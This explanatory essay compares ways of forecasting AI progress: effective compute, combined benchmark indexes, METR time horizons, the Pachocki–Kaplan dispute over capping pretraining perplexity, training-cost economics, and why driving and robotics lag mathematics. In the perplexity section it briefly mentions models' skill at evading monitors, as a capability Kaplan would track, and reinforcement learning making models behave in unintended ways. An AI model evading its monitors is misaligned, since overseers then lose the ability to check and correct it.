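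Effective compute gets this comparison right only because it is calculated from the models' measured abilities. In the equation that Ho and colleagues used for software progress, an ability gain of 0.56 is equivalent to multiplying computation by e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28. GPT-5 therefore counts as having at least 28 times GPT-4.5's effective compute, although it used less actual compute. Nobody could have known that factor before testing GPT-5. Effective compute describes past progress well, but forecasters have to assume a growth rate for its efficiency part, and published estimates run from 1.57-fold to 20-fold a year. The same rate also applies to every domain, so it gives no reason to expect AI to surpass people in mathematics before robotics.

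### Combining many tests into one score

Measuring ability directly avoids guessing how much ability a given amount of computation produces, but a single test is useful only for a while. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

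Ho and colleagues get round this by placing models and tests on one scale. They assume that:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100% along an S-shaped curve, and gives 50% when C equals D. On an imaginary test with D = 2.2 and α = 3, GPT-4o (C = 1.77) should score about 22% and GPT-5 about 79%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. We can then compare two models even if they never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a scale with larger numbers.

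Ho and colleagues tested whether such a combined score predicts results outside the tests that went into it. They used it to predict METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA, a single test of hard science questions. The median across 18 single tests was 0.62, and a few were worse than guessing the average. So the combined score predicts better than most of its parts. But they split the models at random, so the predictions for older models could draw on data from newer ones, which a forecaster wouldn't have.

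Extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones is a harder test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Owen fitted S-shaped curves relating test scores to training computation, then extrapolated to models with ten times as much computation. His average error was about 6 percentage points for a combined set of tasks and 18 points for single tasks. Forecasts of overall ability are therefore fairly good, and much better than forecasts of a particular ability.

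Errors over time can be even larger, because the trend itself changes. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Someone extending the earlier trend would have expected two years of progress at the new rate to take almost four. Individual models can also jump above a trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rose above Anthropic's trend by more than half a year's usual progress in two months.

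Since then the index has been steadier. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Extending Epoch's trend of 16.6 points a year from that score gives about 168 by mid-September 2026, when the leader, GPT-6 Astra, had 166. The projection was off by less than two months of progress, though Epoch may have fitted the trend partly to the same period.

A steady index can hide a sudden change on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, only four points below GPT-6 Astra, or about three months of progress. But on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, Astra succeeded in every completed run while Sol never succeeded. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the index. The sub-indexes help a little. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. These differences between models are small, though, and don't show how either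 model compares with people. An index built from tests on a computer is also little help in judging how well a robot can use its hands.

### The length of tasks

METR's measure uses human time, so an employer can interpret "eight hours" more easily than a score of 166. It also has the best-known forecasting record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at about 50 minutes. At that pace, the time horizon would have been 2.7 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 12 hours, which would have taken 15 months longer on the old trend.

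A faster trend would have done better. Ho and colleagues convert ability into a time horizon with the formula:

minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this gives a horizon of about three hours. The best models gain an estimated 0.55 units of ability a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6. On that trend, the horizon should have been about 8.3 hours half a year after GPT-5, so it reached 12 hours roughly two months early. The same trend predicts a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. At 7.6-fold growth a year, that whole interval covers only about 14 months of progress.

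As with effective compute, fast growth reduces the effect of an error in the target. A target ten times longer delays the predicted date by only about 14 months.

It is less clear what the time horizon measures. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as web searches, while the long ones tend to need specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model's horizon could therefore rise because it knows more rather than because it can work for longer. METR's trend also accelerated by 40% in October 2024, a smaller and later acceleration than in Epoch's index. If both measured the same thing perfectly, their changes would match more closely.

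Mathematics fits this measure worst. People had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so by length it should have been among the last tasks machines completed, long after anything that takes 17 weeks. The test may be unfair, because much of that time went into approaches that failed, and the right route could be far shorter. A developer also needs only one correct proof, whereas the time horizon is based on succeeding half the time.

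### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a different measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI can do comes from how well a network predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it predicts, and equals e raised to the power of the loss when the loss is in natural-logarithm units. A perplexity of 2 means the network's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a coin toss.

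Pachocki published the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models since 2022, measured on a fixed set of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants companies to agree not to cross certain values until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

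Earlier research gives his view some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same architecture, trained on the same text, did about equally well on other tests if they had the same loss, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen below a certain value.

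There is a simple reason why a small fall in loss could produce a large gain in ability. Fogelson and colleagues consider an answer that needs T correct tokens in a row. If L is the avoidable part of the loss, the chance of getting them all right is roughly:

e^(−L × T)

Over 100 tokens, a model with an L of 0.14 succeeds about once in 1.2 million attempts, while a model with half that L succeeds about once in 1,100. *The data black hole at the center of AI* explains that this matters for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. In 1,000 attempts at a problem, the first model has less than a 0.1% chance of producing a correct solution, and the second has a 60% chance. This may partly explain why Astra could do things that Sol couldn't, although the formula treats every token as an independent guess and a real model can correct its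 mistakes as it reasons.

Forecasting with the formula requires knowing L and T. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports Pachocki's own caveat that nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable. When the loss is close to that unavoidable amount, a tiny fall could bring a huge gain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve. This objection to forecasting is hard to answer, since the values for hacking and mathematics are known only because models have already passed them.

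A forecaster who knew that the breakthroughs in mathematics would come at 0.76 would still have got the date wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes nearly seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second. GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, so at the start of 2026 the forecaster would have expected the breakthroughs in the early 2030s. Pachocki expects new abilities in a range about 0.07 below 0.76, and covering that distance would take about three years at the first rate or five months at the second.

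Some of that acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI used data from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that newer models look better partly because they train on more code. Ivanov checked this on open models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Perplexities on code, web pages and other texts were strongly correlated, and his results hardly depended on which he used. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because Ivanov tested other companies' models.

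Anthropic's reply came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objections are to using it as a limit. The most important one for forecasting is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures, which use Anthropic's own version of the ability index:

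| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with GPT-4o instead. Their losses were roughly equal, but o3 scored 22 points higher, or about 16 months of progress on Epoch's trend.

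Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up research.

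Ivanov estimated how much AI progress isn't reflected in loss. He used perplexity and release date to predict the scores on Epoch's index of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The fit had an R² of 0.90, though he reports no test on models outside the sample. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, so roughly half of progress didn't show up in perplexity. If leading closed models are similar, which he says is far from certain, even a perfectly enforced limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

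Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about policy than about prediction. Loss can be measured before post-training begins, so it gives earlier warning than any test of a finished model. Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much lower loss and a much higher score than the company's best released model. But from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved enormously while their loss barely changed, so tracking loss alone would have missed the improvement.

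### Spreading the cost of training

None of these measures of progress requires machines to learn efficiently. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, learned inefficiently but still reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It imitated about 18 years of human games and then played for about 13,300 years against copies of itself, whereas a talented person can get good at the game in well under a year. But AlphaStar's 13,300 years took only 44 days, because many games ran at once.

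The economics work in a similar way, because, as Patel argues, a company can spread the cost of one training run over billions of sessions. If training costs F, running one session costs v, and there are n sessions, then:

cost per session = F/n + v

As a hypothetical example, suppose training costs $1 billion, and each session costs $5 to run and replaces an hour of work that costs $50. The company breaks even after about 22 million sessions. Over two billion sessions, training adds only 50 cents to each, for a total of $5.50. Training could cost 90 times as much before a person became cheaper. Until then, inefficient training would reduce the company's profits but wouldn't change who does the work.

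The result reverses when a task is rare. If only one firm uses a procedure, for 5,000 hours in all, and replacing people saves $45 an hour, the firm should spend at most $225,000 teaching it to a model. Hiring 200 experts, in line with Patel's "hundreds" for each skill, would cost $800,000 for one 40-hour week at $100 an hour. A new employee who needs a week to learn the procedure costs $2,000 to train.

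### Common tasks and unfamiliar ones

Patel draws a similar distinction between common tasks and tasks far from anything in the training data, and he thinks sample efficiency still matters for the second kind. He notes that older technology automated much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents because that work was so predictable.

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), the language model researcher Nathan Lambert objected to Patel's earlier emphasis on human-like learning. He argued that AI systems don't have to learn the way people do, and that models could get much the same result with more context about a job and better ways of using it. In the invented example, the firm would put its manual in the prompt instead of paying for training. The ARC-AGI-3 games give Lambert some support, since a model with a good memory learned them in fewer moves than people. But much of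 what an employee learns in the first month isn't written down, and it is unclear how well a model could collect it.

Mathematics is an awkward case for Patel. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as far from the training data as a text can be, because nobody had written one. Each step of the proof may resemble steps in the training data, with only the combination being new, but that makes the distinction much less useful for forecasting. Most unfamiliar problems at work are also new combinations of familiar steps, and nobody can measure distance from the training data before a model succeeds or fails.

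### What holds back cars and robots

Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience count. His estimate is right for Tesla. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles represent about 330 million hours of driving, which is about 3,600 times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake.

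Tesla almost certainly has enough ordinary driving data, since something that happens once in a million miles has happened to its customers about 10,000 times. Waymo's driverless cars have driven a fiftieth as many miles, yet they need no supervision. They have more kinds of sensors and operate in a limited area, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Tesla may still lack some particular kind of data, but the total number of miles is evidently a poor predictor.

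The size of the onboard computer may matter more. Tesla's can hold about 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models have. A company could test this by putting a much larger network in the car and training it on the same data, but no company has published the results of such a test. Byrnes doubts that size is the problem.

Another explanation is that driving requires extreme reliability. In mathematics, a model that finds a proof once in 100 independent attempts has a 99% chance of finding one within 500, and a proof checker can discard the failed attempts, but a car can't undo a crash. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. Cutting errors tenfold would then take about three million times as much. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, each tenfold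 improvement takes six years. Nobody knows whether driving follows the same law as text, and better sensors or cautious rules can remove some errors with far less computation. Still, the estimate shows how a car that already drives well could take years more to become reliable enough.

Robots have the same problem at a lower level. If a robot succeeds at 96% of its tasks and the failures are independent, it completes ten in a row 66% of the time and 100 in a row less than 2% of the time. Someone has to be nearby to deal with the failures. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, where a dropped part does little harm.

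The case for a data shortage is stronger for robots than for cars. Patel argues that the machines themselves are good enough, because a person can learn to control almost any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours. He says developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but that this still isn't enough for complex, open-ended tasks. That is little data compared with the 20 trillion tokens of a language model, which would take about 7.5 billion hours to read at 2,000 words an hour. It is still far more than a person gets, since one million hours is about 170 years of waking life. So "robots lack data" and "robots learn inefficiently" describe the same gap, but they suggest different remedies.

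The result with the simulated humanoid suggests a third remedy. General language models are trained mostly on text, images and code, yet the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If knowledge from other sources transfers this well to real robots, they might improve quickly without billions of hours of their own data, but one test in simulation is too little evidence to rely on.

### Two groups of cases

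The four domains are too few to choose between these explanations, and they amount to roughly two cases. Mathematics and hacking both offer unlimited practice on a computer, quick checks of success, failures with minor consequences and no limit on the size of the model. Driving and robotics have few of these advantages. Any measure that is higher for mathematics and hacking would appear to predict the order correctly, even if it had nothing to do with the cause. If six measures each ranked the two groups by coin toss, there would be a 98% chance that at least one ranked them correctly.

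There is little more evidence about predicting dates. The ability index and the time horizon have been useful for forecasts months ahead, but growth in both sped up in 2024, and OpenAI's loss curve changed direction sharply in 2026. Forecasts based on these measures missed those changes and could easily miss the next one.

Domains that separate the possible causes would be more informative. A company could use a physical job with few demonstrations but harmless failures, such as sorting laundry, to test whether data or reliability matters more. Long-range business decisions would test the opposite combination, since much has been written about them but it can take years to learn whether one was right. If machines surpass people at such decisions before they can sort laundry, quick checking will look less important than it does now.
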